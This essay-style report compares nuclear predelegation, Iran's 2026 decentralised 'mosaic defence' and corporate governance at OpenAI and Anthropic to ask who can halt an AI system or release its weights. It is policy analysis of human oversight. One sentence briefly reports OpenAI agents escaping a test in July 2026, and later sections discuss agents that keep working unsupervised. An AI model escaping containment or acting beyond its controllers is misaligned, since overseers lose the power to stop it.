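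SAC found a better compromise for its bombers, called positive control. Crews could take off on a doubtful warning and fly towards their targets, but had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. This let the bombers escape an attack on their bases without committing the United States to war. Missiles don't offer this option because nobody can recall them after launch.

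### When the president is wounded

On March 30, 1981, a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Vice President George Bush was on a plane in Texas. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters, "I am in control here, in the White House". He also said he was next in line after Bush, although the law puts two leaders of Congress ahead of the secretary of state. He said the military's alert level had not changed, then learned that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had raised the readiness of some bomber crews. At the hospital, FBI agents took Reagan's clothes as evidence, along with the card he needed to identify himself when ordering a nuclear attack.

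Officials had made Haig's mistake before. According to notes from Johnson's 1964 meeting on predelegation, the power would pass from the president to the vice president and then to the defence secretary. There was no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was legally next in line. The officials seem to have confused presidential succession with the military chain of command.

Feaver and Geers argue that when a nuclear attack may have killed the president or cut off contact, predelegation works better than either legal succession or passing command down through the defence secretary and the generals. Legal succession may be too slow, and may hand the decision to an official who knows little about nuclear war. Passing command down the chain is faster but legally doubtful, and could produce "multiple presidents" if communications with several leaders kept failing and returning.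 Under predelegation, a known commander has defined permission to use nuclear weapons, and a surviving president can take back control.

The 1981 shooting suggests a limit to this argument. A commander can easily recognise that Washington has been destroyed, but the situation in 1981 was less clear. Reagan was alive but under anaesthetic, and the vice president was reachable but had not taken over Reagan's powers. It is unclear whether this would have met the conditions for predelegated authority if an attack had come.

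### Britain's letters and the Soviet Perimeter system

Britain has a simpler way to give orders after an attack has destroyed its government. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that such an attack has happened. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

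The letters strengthen "always" more than "never". British submarines don't need a code from shore to launch, so the crew's discipline is the main protection against misuse. But the commander doesn't have to guess what the prime minister wanted, unless the letter leaves the choice to him. The letters' existence is public but their contents are secret, so an enemy planning to destroy London can't be sure the submarines won't retaliate. A prime minister who considers retaliation pointless can forbid it without the enemy knowing.

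The Soviet Union built a more automated system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article on Valery Yarynich, the colonel who had perfected it. Dr Surikov, a Soviet insider, said in an interview released to the National Security Archive that knowledgeable leaders did not trust the Soviet command system to survive an attack and respond effectively. Surikov thought this was the main reason Soviet planning favoured striking first.

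Blair (1993) described how Perimeter worked. The General Staff, the top military command, first had to activate it by sending part of the codes that unlocked the weapons. Perimeter then monitored for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. If it detected both, it formed a launch order and sent it by buried radio antenna to distant emergency communications rockets, which would broadcast it to the surviving forces.

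Evidence is mixed on the human role in the Soviet Perimeter system. Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures". Yarynich said that officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) discusses interviews suggesting that the system may have needed no human approval, and others that cast doubt on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The best-supported reading is that people had to switch Perimeter on and that a crew was present at the end, but it is much less certain whether that crew could refuse.

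Perimeter may have made an accidental war less likely. Leaders who fear that the first missiles will kill them are under pressure to launch as soon as they get a warning, which may be false. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a website by the arms researcher Pavel Podvig, explains that Soviet leaders could instead send a "preliminary command" that readied the forces and allowed retaliation only if several conditions were met, probably including loss of contact with the centre. They could then wait to see whether the warning was real. This benefit required only that the leaders trust the system, even if the enemy didn't know about it.

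### What happened aboard B-59

The Soviet submarine B-59 is a famous case in which shared control supposedly prevented a nuclear war. In October 1962, it and three other submarines sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On October 27, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small practice depth charges to make B-59 surface. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) warns that the details are controversial, but gives the usual version, in which the captain could fire the torpedo only if all three senior officers agreed, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

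*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the best-known witness account, does not mention such a rule. Orlov, who headed the radio intelligence team, describes temperatures above 45°C and men fainting in the bad air. He says Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach the General Staff, thought war might have begun, and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down and decided to surface after "consulting with" Arkhipov and the deputy political officer. Orlov's wording leaves it unclear whether Savitsky needed their consent or just wanted their advice.

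Other sources disagree about who could authorise the torpedo. The Russian book that published Orlov's account said that only the Soviet defence minister could, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on another of the four submarines, the officer responsible for the weapon told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. But the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Such instructions would have been a form of predelegation. Peace News presents the three-officer rule as fact but cites no order containing it.

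In the fullest account, from the National Security Archive (2022), the worst moment came after B-59 had surfaced. American planes flew low overhead with searchlights, firing their guns near the submarine. Savitsky thought he was under attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

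Even this version is partly second-hand, because it relies on Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, remembered Savitsky reaching the control room and giving the order before Arkhipov shouted down to stop. Arkhipov's only public account doesn't mention his own role, and he avoided discussing whether anyone had nearly used the nuclear torpedo. The other submarine commanders doubted that Savitsky had given the order Orlov described.

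B-59 is therefore poor evidence for a formal quorum rule, but better evidence for having a second senior person present who can see what is happening and whom the commander will listen to. Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff, so only one of its four submarines could have him aboard. The case also shows a basic problem with predelegation, which relies on commanders' judgement when they are cut off and under attack and that judgement is likely to be worst. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concluded that unreliable communications and broken equipment might more than once have led the captains to consider using nuclear weapons.

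### Judging a system that nobody tested

The lack of any known unauthorised launch is only mildly reassuring. If the American permissions had carried a constant 4% annual risk of such a launch from 1959 to 1976, there would still have been about a 50% chance of getting through all 17 years without one. The record is strong evidence only against annual risks of about 16% or more, which would be very high.

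The relevant record is also much shorter than 17 years. The permissions mattered only if a commander believed that an attack had begun and that he could not reach the president, and this seems never to have happened. However, one fault can produce both conditions at once, so a system that treats lost contact as evidence of an attack has to withstand such faults. In November 1961, SAC lost contact with its missile-warning radars and with air defence headquarters at the same moment, and ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Crews in the air confirmed that there had been no attack.

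Two incidents on the same day as the B-59 crisis are closer to what critics of predelegation fear. American fighters, each with a single pilot, took off in Alaska to protect a spy plane that had strayed over Siberia. The military chiefs who ordered the flight did not know that the fighters were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. Over Cuba, two Soviet generals had another American spy plane shot down without Moscow's approval, and Washington assumed that the Soviet leadership had decided to escalate. That missile was conventional, but the incident shows how subordinates acting alone can mislead an enemy about their leaders' intentions.

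The benefits of predelegation are no easier to measure, because no nuclear-armed state has lost its leadership to an attack. Iran, whose leaders were killed in 2026, had no nuclear weapons. We don't know whether the American commanders would have carried out their orders, whether their communications would have worked, or whether the enemy would have stopped fighting after destroying Washington.

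Feaver and Geers see predelegation as a cheap defence against decapitation, because communications that could survive any attack would cost far too much. They consider its risks tolerable if commanders strictly follow their instructions, but not trivial. For example, Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Feaver and Geers find the case for predelegation much stronger for air defence, where time is very short and a mistake is less likely to start a wider war.

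Blair sought to reduce the need for haste. Wellerstein cites him among the analysts who argue that the United States should be confident enough to absorb a first strike without retaliating at once. This would remove one of the main reasons for letting a single person launch quickly, but somebody would still have to survive and give an order, so it is only a partial alternative to predelegation.

Ellsberg objected that a secret arrangement cannot deter anyone. If Soviet planners believed that killing the president would prevent retaliation, a secret order to the head of SAC would not have changed their minds. Suppose each of seven commanders had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of starting a nuclear war without good reason. Together, they would add about 0.07 percentage points to the annual risk. If an enemy attack would be equally bad, predelegation reduces the total risk only if it makes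 such an attack more than 0.07 percentage points less likely each year. A secret arrangement cannot do this through deterrence.

This is a strong argument, but the secrecy was incomplete. One head of SAC told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons, and Goldwater discussed the matter in public, so Soviet planners may have assumed that such authority existed. Podvig's account of the preliminary command also suggests that predelegation can help even when it is secret, because leaders who trust their subordinates to respond can take longer to check a warning. But if deterrence was the aim, Johnson's public denial worked against it.

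### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Much of the case against nuclear predelegation depends on a launch being irreversible. Most AI halts can be reversed, so the nuclear record is a weak argument against letting each of several people halt an AI system. It is a much better argument against letting each of them publish the system's weights, because publication can't be undone.

Unlike a missile, which stays in its silo without orders, an AI agent may keep working when its controllers are silent. Predelegation preserves a power to act after an attack, whereas the controllers of an AI agent need to preserve the power to stop it. The nearest nuclear model is positive control, under which bombers turned back unless they received an order to continue. An agent could similarly stop unless someone regularly renewed its permission, although an attacker could then halt it by cutting its communications.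 The AI equivalent of Perimeter would be an arrangement to publish a company's weights automatically if its leaders were killed. This might deter an attack, but a false alarm could do permanent damage.

Ellsberg's point about secrecy does apply to AI. Deputies who can halt a system preserve that power after an attack even if nobody knows about them, but they deter an attack only if the attacker knows they exist. Britain's letters suggest a way to deter attackers without revealing whom to threaten. A company could announce that several people can halt its system without naming them.

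The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest for theft. A stolen warhead is missing from the inventory and still has its coded lock. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything, and an unencrypted copy has no lock. Authorities who recover a stolen warhead know the thief no longer has it, but a developer that recovers a stolen hard drive cannot know how many copies the thief has made.

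## What happened when Iran's leaders were killed in 2026?

Iran kept fighting after an Israeli air strike killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several top commanders on February 28, 2026. Iranian forces hit back across the region within hours and were still firing more than five weeks later, when a ceasefire began. They had prepared for such an attack by letting local commanders act without orders from the capital, a form of predelegation. But on the second day the foreign minister disowned an attack on Oman. A week into the war, the president announced an end to strikes on neighbouring countries, but the strikes continued.

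### The mosaic defence

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, or the Guard, exists to protect Iran's political system. It has its own army, navy and air units, controls the ballistic missiles, and commands a volunteer militia, the Basij. In 2005 it announced a doctrine called mosaic defence. According to Connell's *Iran's Military Doctrine*, the doctrine divided the Guard's command into 31 parts, one for the city of Tehran and one for each of 30 provinces. General Mohammad Ali Jafari, the plan's main author, oversaw the division in September 2008 as the Guard's commander, according to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026).

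The Guard had watched Iraq's army collapse during the American invasion of 2003 and wanted each province to be able to defend itself. The plan assumed a land war, in which the Guard and the Basij would ambush the invaders and their supply lines. Provincial commanders also got more freedom to deal with threats at home.

It is less clear what provincial commanders could do in a missile war. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist at the Washington Institute, says they can make their own decisions when they lose contact with Tehran (RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*), but he was describing defence against an invading force. An article in Just Security says all 31 commands had authority to launch without asking. Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line* reports that the Guard had delegated power far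 down the ranks before the war, leaving mid-ranking officers able to attack neighbouring states. Iran has not published the orders, so outsiders can't tell which officers could fire which weapons, or at whom.

Reza Talaeinik, the deputy defence minister, said every Guard commander had also named successors three ranks down. Succession differs from mosaic defence, which lets many people act at once, because only one person holds each post at a time. Like other spare holders, successors help only if one attack cannot remove them all, so a commander and the successors should never be in the same room.

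### Five weeks of war

On February 28, many of the leaders were in the same room. Khamenei was meeting senior defence officials at his compound in Tehran when the strike hit, according to *Killing Khamenei* (Usher, 2026). It killed him along with Guard commander Mohammad Pakpour, the armed forces' chief of staff, the defence minister and the head of the defence council. The Irish Times (2026) put the total at 30 key officials. Pakpour had replaced a commander whom Israel killed in 2025.

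Iran struck the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. A three-member council, including President Masoud Pezeshkian, took over the next day, and by the fifth day Ahmad Vahidi was running the Guard. On March 8, Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader. The opening strike had badly wounded him, and he did not appear in public.

Israel kept killing senior officials. Within 48 hours in mid-March, it killed the head of the Basij, the intelligence minister and Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which brings together the country's military and political leaders. A Guard veteran, Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, replaced Larijani. In early April, an Israeli strike killed the Guard's intelligence chief (DW, 2026), whose predecessor had also died in an Israeli strike.

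The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on April 7, 38 days after the first strike. By then, American forces said they had hit more than 2,000 command and communications sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’*. The truce broke down on July 8. That month, Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) observed that the regime had not collapsed, though some had expected the war to bring it down.

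The succession was less orderly than Talaeinik had promised. Mojtaba Khamenei did not fill many of the vacant security posts until August 9 and 10 (Al-Monitor (2026)). His appointees included Vahidi, who had taken charge of the Guard five months earlier. Until then, the forces had evidently managed with acting commanders or with none.

Continuing to fire is also a low standard of success. Colin Clarke, director of the Soufan Center, a security think tank, told RFE/RL that scattered units are harder to find and destroy but do less damage because they cannot combine their fire.

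### Attacks that officials disowned

On March 1, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and others hit the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. One of the drones at Duqm struck a building where foreign workers lived and injured one person, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that the attack on Oman "was not our choice". He said the military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance (Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026)).

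This is the clearest official admission that an attack went beyond what the government wanted. Connell had warned about 16 years earlier that decentralising the Guard could cause unintended escalation, especially in the Persian Gulf. But Araghchi had a motive to blame the soldiers, because Iran needed Oman's goodwill. He also promoted the same system as a strength, posting that mosaic defence let Iran decide when and how the war would end (The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*).

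Two other incidents are weaker evidence. Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile on March 4, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of attacking an airport with drones the next day. Iran's military chief denied both attacks. If the denials were false, the incidents could have resulted from a local commander's decision, a navigation error or an order that Tehran wanted to hide.

On March 7, Pezeshkian apologised on television to neighbouring countries. He said the armed forces had lost their commanders and "acted on their own authority", according to The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026). He added that they should no longer attack neighbours unless those countries attacked Iran. Strikes on the Gulf states continued that day and into the night, hitting airports and desalination plants. After hardliners called him weak, Pezeshkian said on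 March 8 that the enemy had misinterpreted his words.

Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) points out that the Guard had answered only to Khamenei, so its leaders may have ignored a president they had never obeyed. The continued attacks therefore do not prove that nobody could call the local commanders off. The president's order also had a large loophole. An armed forces spokesman said soon afterwards that Iran had hit only countries that gave the Americans space to attack from. On that view, a commander could keep bombing the Gulf and claim to be following the order.

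The government later defended most of the attacks it had seemed to regret. Araghchi said strikes near Gulf cities were aimed at American troops who had moved from their bases into hotels (Dawn (2026)). Duqm is therefore the only named attack that a senior official openly said Tehran had not chosen.

### Getting the firing to stop

Kuwait, the Emirates and Qatar reported missile or drone attacks in the hours after the April ceasefire began. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, blamed Iran's decentralised command and suggested Tehran find a "carrier pigeon" to tell its remote troops to stop (Washington Examiner's *Hegseth touts ‘overwhelming victory’ in Iran as military takes backseat during ceasefire*).

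Hegseth's explanation that messages were slow may be right, but it also suited him, because it made the bombing look effective and the truce look sound. Some of the attacks could instead have been reprisals, since Iranian state media had reported an American and Israeli strike on an oil refinery a few hours earlier (Kyiv Post's *Iran Ceasefire Under Strain as Gulf Attacks Continue, US Says Objectives Achieved*). The Guard denied launching anything since the truce (Bernama's *Iran Denies Launching Missiles At Gulf States After Ceasefire* (2026)). The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American think tank, thought that Iraqi militias allied with Iran had probably sent at least some of the drones that reached the Gulf in the following days.

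The order to stop mostly worked. Chehayeb, Ammar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Israel says Iran launched missiles in first bombardment since fragile ceasefire* that Iran fired no more missiles at Israel until June 7. Somebody reached the missile crews and made them stop for two months, which would be surprising if 31 commands were still fighting separate wars.

The Guard's navy seems to have been following the people in charge when it closed the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Gulf, although the closure looks like another case of lost control. On April 17, Araghchi, who was not one of those people, declared the strait "completely open". The next day, the navy attacked several ships and closed it again. The Institute for the Study of War attributes this to Vahidi and his inner circle, and the Supreme National Security Council publicly backed the closure.

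Dealing with several power centres was slow even when nobody disobeyed. A Pakistani official who followed the peace talks said Iran sometimes took two or three days to reply and apparently had no single body making decisions (Reuters' *Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role* (2026)).

### Why command survived

Many analysts credit the doctrine for Iran's resilience after the killings. Small Wars Journal (2026), for example, links that resilience to semi-autonomous regional units that could operate without higher command. Araghchi's remarks about isolated units support this explanation for the first days of the war.

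The Guard seems to have taken power after the killings, rather than already running military affairs with Khamenei as a figurehead. Earlier control by the Guard could explain the speed of the response, but it fits poorly with the reporting. The New Arab reports that Khamenei had personally overseen military strategy. Reuters describes the Guard's dominance as an abrupt break with the past and says Mojtaba Khamenei mainly approves what the generals have decided.

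Alternatively, the central bodies may never have lost control. Sascha Bruchmann, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told RFE/RL in March that the scale of Iran's barrages implied a working command system. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) argues that hitting four Gulf states within hours points to a plan made beforehand rather than local initiative. This counts against Pezeshkian's story, but less against the doctrine, since isolated units could also have carried out a plan they received before the war. Robert Tollast, of the Royal United Services Institute, added that even commanders who know what to do without orders need some communications (RUSI's *Military briefing*, 2026).

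The explanations may each fit a different part of the war. Iran's forces were probably following standing instructions in the first days, and by April a small group led by the Guard was directing events from Tehran. If so, mosaic defence had to work only until central command recovered.

None of the records that could settle this are public. The pre-war orders would show whether Duqm was on a list of approved targets. Logs of contact with Tehran would be even more useful, because they would show whether units that lost contact kept firing as much as the others. If they did, the doctrine kept the attacks going, and if they stopped firing, central control mattered more. Records of who approved operations before February 28 would help show whether Khamenei was a figurehead.

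Command survived but passed to different people. According to *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026), Vahidi and three allies reportedly pressured the clerics who chose the new supreme leader, in some cases threatening them and their families. So insiders who already commanded the weapons may have taken over a system built to prevent the loss of control.

### What carries over to AI

Iran's experience is good evidence that a power can survive the leader's death if others can already use it. It is weaker evidence that this arrangement also makes the power harder to switch off. Units with standing permission to fire can continue without new orders, so a ceasefire has to reach every one of them.

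Iran passed the power to act down to lower levels but kept the power to stop at the centre. Proposals to make AI easy to halt and hard to release do the reverse, so they would make restarting difficult, whereas Iran had difficulty stopping. A company whose AI agents keep working when nobody is left to supervise them is more like Iran.

Pezeshkian's failure also suggests that a stop order has little effect unless the people who receive it already accept the sender's right to give it. A company can settle this in advance by telling its data-centre staff whose order to obey if the chief executive is missing.

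The two cases differ greatly. Guard officers shared a cause, had trained for nearly 20 years and could use their own judgement, whereas an AI agent may follow its last instruction long after it has stopped making sense. Iran could run out of missiles, but a copied model doesn't get used up. Iran's enemies were also trying to destroy its command, not capture it, so we can learn little from the war about how well devolved authority would withstand a stolen password.

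## Who really holds power inside companies?

The people named in a company's charter often don't hold the real power. The charter gives them the right to issue orders, but those orders take effect only if staff obey them and suppliers keep the machines running. OpenAI's directors discovered this in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within five days. But at other companies, one person has been able to switch off or alter more than anyone had planned for.

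### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including its commercial subsidiary. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of building AGI that benefits humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without consulting anyone.

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. The other two were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who lost the chair and resigned from the company that day. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

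On Sunday night the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days, Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs for everyone, unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, on which Adam D'Angelo was the only one of those four directors to keep a seat.

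No court overturned the dismissal. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review it, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to dismiss him. The firm also found that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

The decision failed because OpenAI's board controlled the company but not what made it valuable. The staff could leave. Microsoft owned the servers that ran the models and had a licence to much of the technology, so staff who moved there could have continued similar work. Resigning alone is a large risk, but Microsoft's job offer removed most of it, and each employee could see from the letter that nearly everyone else was prepared to go. Davidson describes the same effect in military coups, where people join the side they expect to win. Many employees also had money at stake,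 because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Under the charter, dismissing the chief executive required four votes out of six. In practice it also required the consent of Microsoft and most of the staff, which the directors had not tried to get. They gave the staff almost no explanation and had no permanent replacement ready. The case shows that the legal right to dismiss a popular chief executive is not enough to remove one, though a better-prepared board might have won.

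It is also weaker evidence about halting a model than it may seem. To replace a leader, a board needs hundreds of people to cooperate for months, but it can halt a model if a few engineers follow orders for a few minutes. The same board might well have managed to switch off a model for a weekend, but keeping it off against the wishes of the staff would have been much harder, since Microsoft was offering to hire them all.

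The old board also had little control over releases. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before that board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to the New York Times. In both cases, the people who ran the servers put a model into use without having to defy an order, and those with the formal authority to object found out afterwards.

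### What OpenAI's foundation can stop

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation's control comes from a separate right to appoint all the company's directors and remove them at any time, not from the size of its stake.

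This resembles the power the old board used against Altman, and it would run into the same difficulty if the staff and the main supplier of computing power objected. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they would mostly be supervising themselves.

Under the terms agreed with Delaware, its safety and security committee can require safety measures, including stopping a model's release, even when the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. At the time of the reorganisation, the committee had four members, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

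Blocking a model's release is easier to sustain than dismissing the chief executive. Staff have to wait, but they keep their jobs and their boss, and the company can keep selling its older models. But the committee has to know that a release is coming, and the old board didn't know about ChatGPT's in advance. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until certain safety measures were in place. He would not say whether it had ever done so, so outsiders can't tell whether the power works.

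The terms expressly mention release but are less clear about how far the committee could go in halting a running system. This matters because harm can come before release, as it did with the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026.

The agreement may also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

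### Two bodies above Anthropic

Anthropic split the power over its board between two bodies. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The lawyers who designed the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the directors. The other is a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders. It holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

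Anthropic completed that sale in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders control the general vote because the people who bought ordinary shares hold only 49.9% of it between them. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

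On paper, the trust controls the board, but only by four seats to three, so a single resignation in 2026 was enough to remove its majority. One of the trust's directors left in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie, so he and the two other directors the trust had not chosen could have outvoted the trust's side during those months, although there is no evidence that they did.

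Other people may also be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to do so together, since employees receive a class of shares that vote only on certain limited matters. In June, before the filing was public, Fortune reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. The author loops found no such route in the company's charter as it stood in October, and guessed that it was in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. Such an override is a sensible precaution against trustees who go wrong, but it also means that the trust keeps its power only as long as those other groups tolerate it.

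The trust's influence over Claude is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to train and release Claude. Under the October charter, the trust was entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The directors it had chosen could then try to prevent the transfer.

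If the trustees wanted to halt a model that the executives wanted to keep running, they would have to work through the board, which could order the halt and replace a chief executive who refused. At OpenAI, the attempt to replace the chief executive failed. Two of Anthropic's seven directors are founders, and the trust's candidates would be asking staff to turn against founders whom many of the staff joined the company to work for. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Nobody outside the company can say how the staff would behave, because the trust has never publicly tried to overrule the founders.

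Anthropic's suppliers also have influence. Zinner reports that Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%. Their shares carry no vote on general matters, but suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner finds no sign that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its offer strongly influenced the outcome.

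### If several founders were lost at once

The founders' share comes with an unusually explicit plan for losing the people in charge. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct or another "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share ends once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

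Suppose an attack kills some of the seven and nobody replaces them. If a majority means a majority of those who remain, the rules work as follows.

| Founders left | Needed to direct the share | Founder control |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | continues |
| 5 | 3 | continues |
| 4 | 3 | continues |
| 3 | 2 | continues |
| 2 | 2 | ends after 90 days |
| 1 | 1 | ends after 90 days |

The number of founders needed to direct the share falls as founders die, so if four died, the other three could still act, whereas a fixed quorum of four would block them. This also makes capture easier, because an attacker must corrupt four founders while all seven are alive but only two after killing four. For up to 90 days, a lone survivor could hold more than half of the general vote, but could fill only three of the seven board seats because the trust elects the rest.

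If each holder has a 20% chance of being put out of reach by a separate attack, the illustrative figure used earlier, the chance that fewer than three of seven remain is about 0.5%. A single event, such as a fire at a meeting, could also kill all seven. Khamenei's commanders died together in much this way. Adding a 1% chance of such an event raises the total to about 1.5%, most of it from that one event.

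Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that each of the seven can name successors confidentially and in order of preference. Successors count towards the minimum of three, according to a Reuters story on an early copy of the filing, reprinted by Ya Libnan. The founders' share could therefore outlive all of the founders if each had a willing successor who could take over quickly.

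Keeping the names confidential hides the successors from attackers, but it might cause trouble in an emergency. Staff who had just lost their leaders would need a quick way to check that people they had never thought of as being in charge really were the chosen successors.

If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the rules divide the votes of the founders' share in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. This gives the decision to the investors the founders' share was supposed to protect the company from. An attacker who also owned a lot of stock might therefore gain from setting the surviving founders against each other.

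If the share does end, ordinary shareholders would elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer couldn't replace all the directors in one year. The trust would keep its majority, and Mowshowitz concludes that it would run the company once enough founders had left.

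Control of the board might shift before control of the votes does. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors. If both died and every other seat was full, the trust's directors would outnumber the others four to one and could appoint a new chief executive without waiting out the 90 days.

So an attack on the founders would probably leave Anthropic with a lawful controller, but it might not leave anyone able to run the systems. One of the seven, Tom Brown, is in charge of computing, and the others have spent years learning things that a successor could not learn by acquiring their shares. The voting rules also don't settle whose order an engineer should obey on the first night, before the directors have met, and that night may matter more for halting an AI system than the next 90 days.

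### Halting on one person's order

Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Elon Musk had told a senior engineer at his company SpaceX to cut its Starlink satellite internet service in areas including part of Ukraine's Kherson region. According to the report, he gave the order in late September 2022, while Ukraine's army was retaking land in the south, and staff disabled at least 100 terminals. Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with one another, surveillance drones lost their connection, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav stalled. Ukraine retook the town some weeks later.

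SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. It pointed to an earlier statement that it was fully committed to serving Ukraine. Musk had said that Starlink would never turn off its terminals there. The account rests on anonymous sources who describe the event in detail, but the company disputes it.

In a better-known case, Musk refused an urgent request to extend Starlink coverage to the area near the Crimean coast for a Ukrainian drone attack. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there, but later corrected this to say it had never been on. In the terms used for AI, Musk refused a release near Crimea, whereas he reportedly ordered a halt in Kherson.

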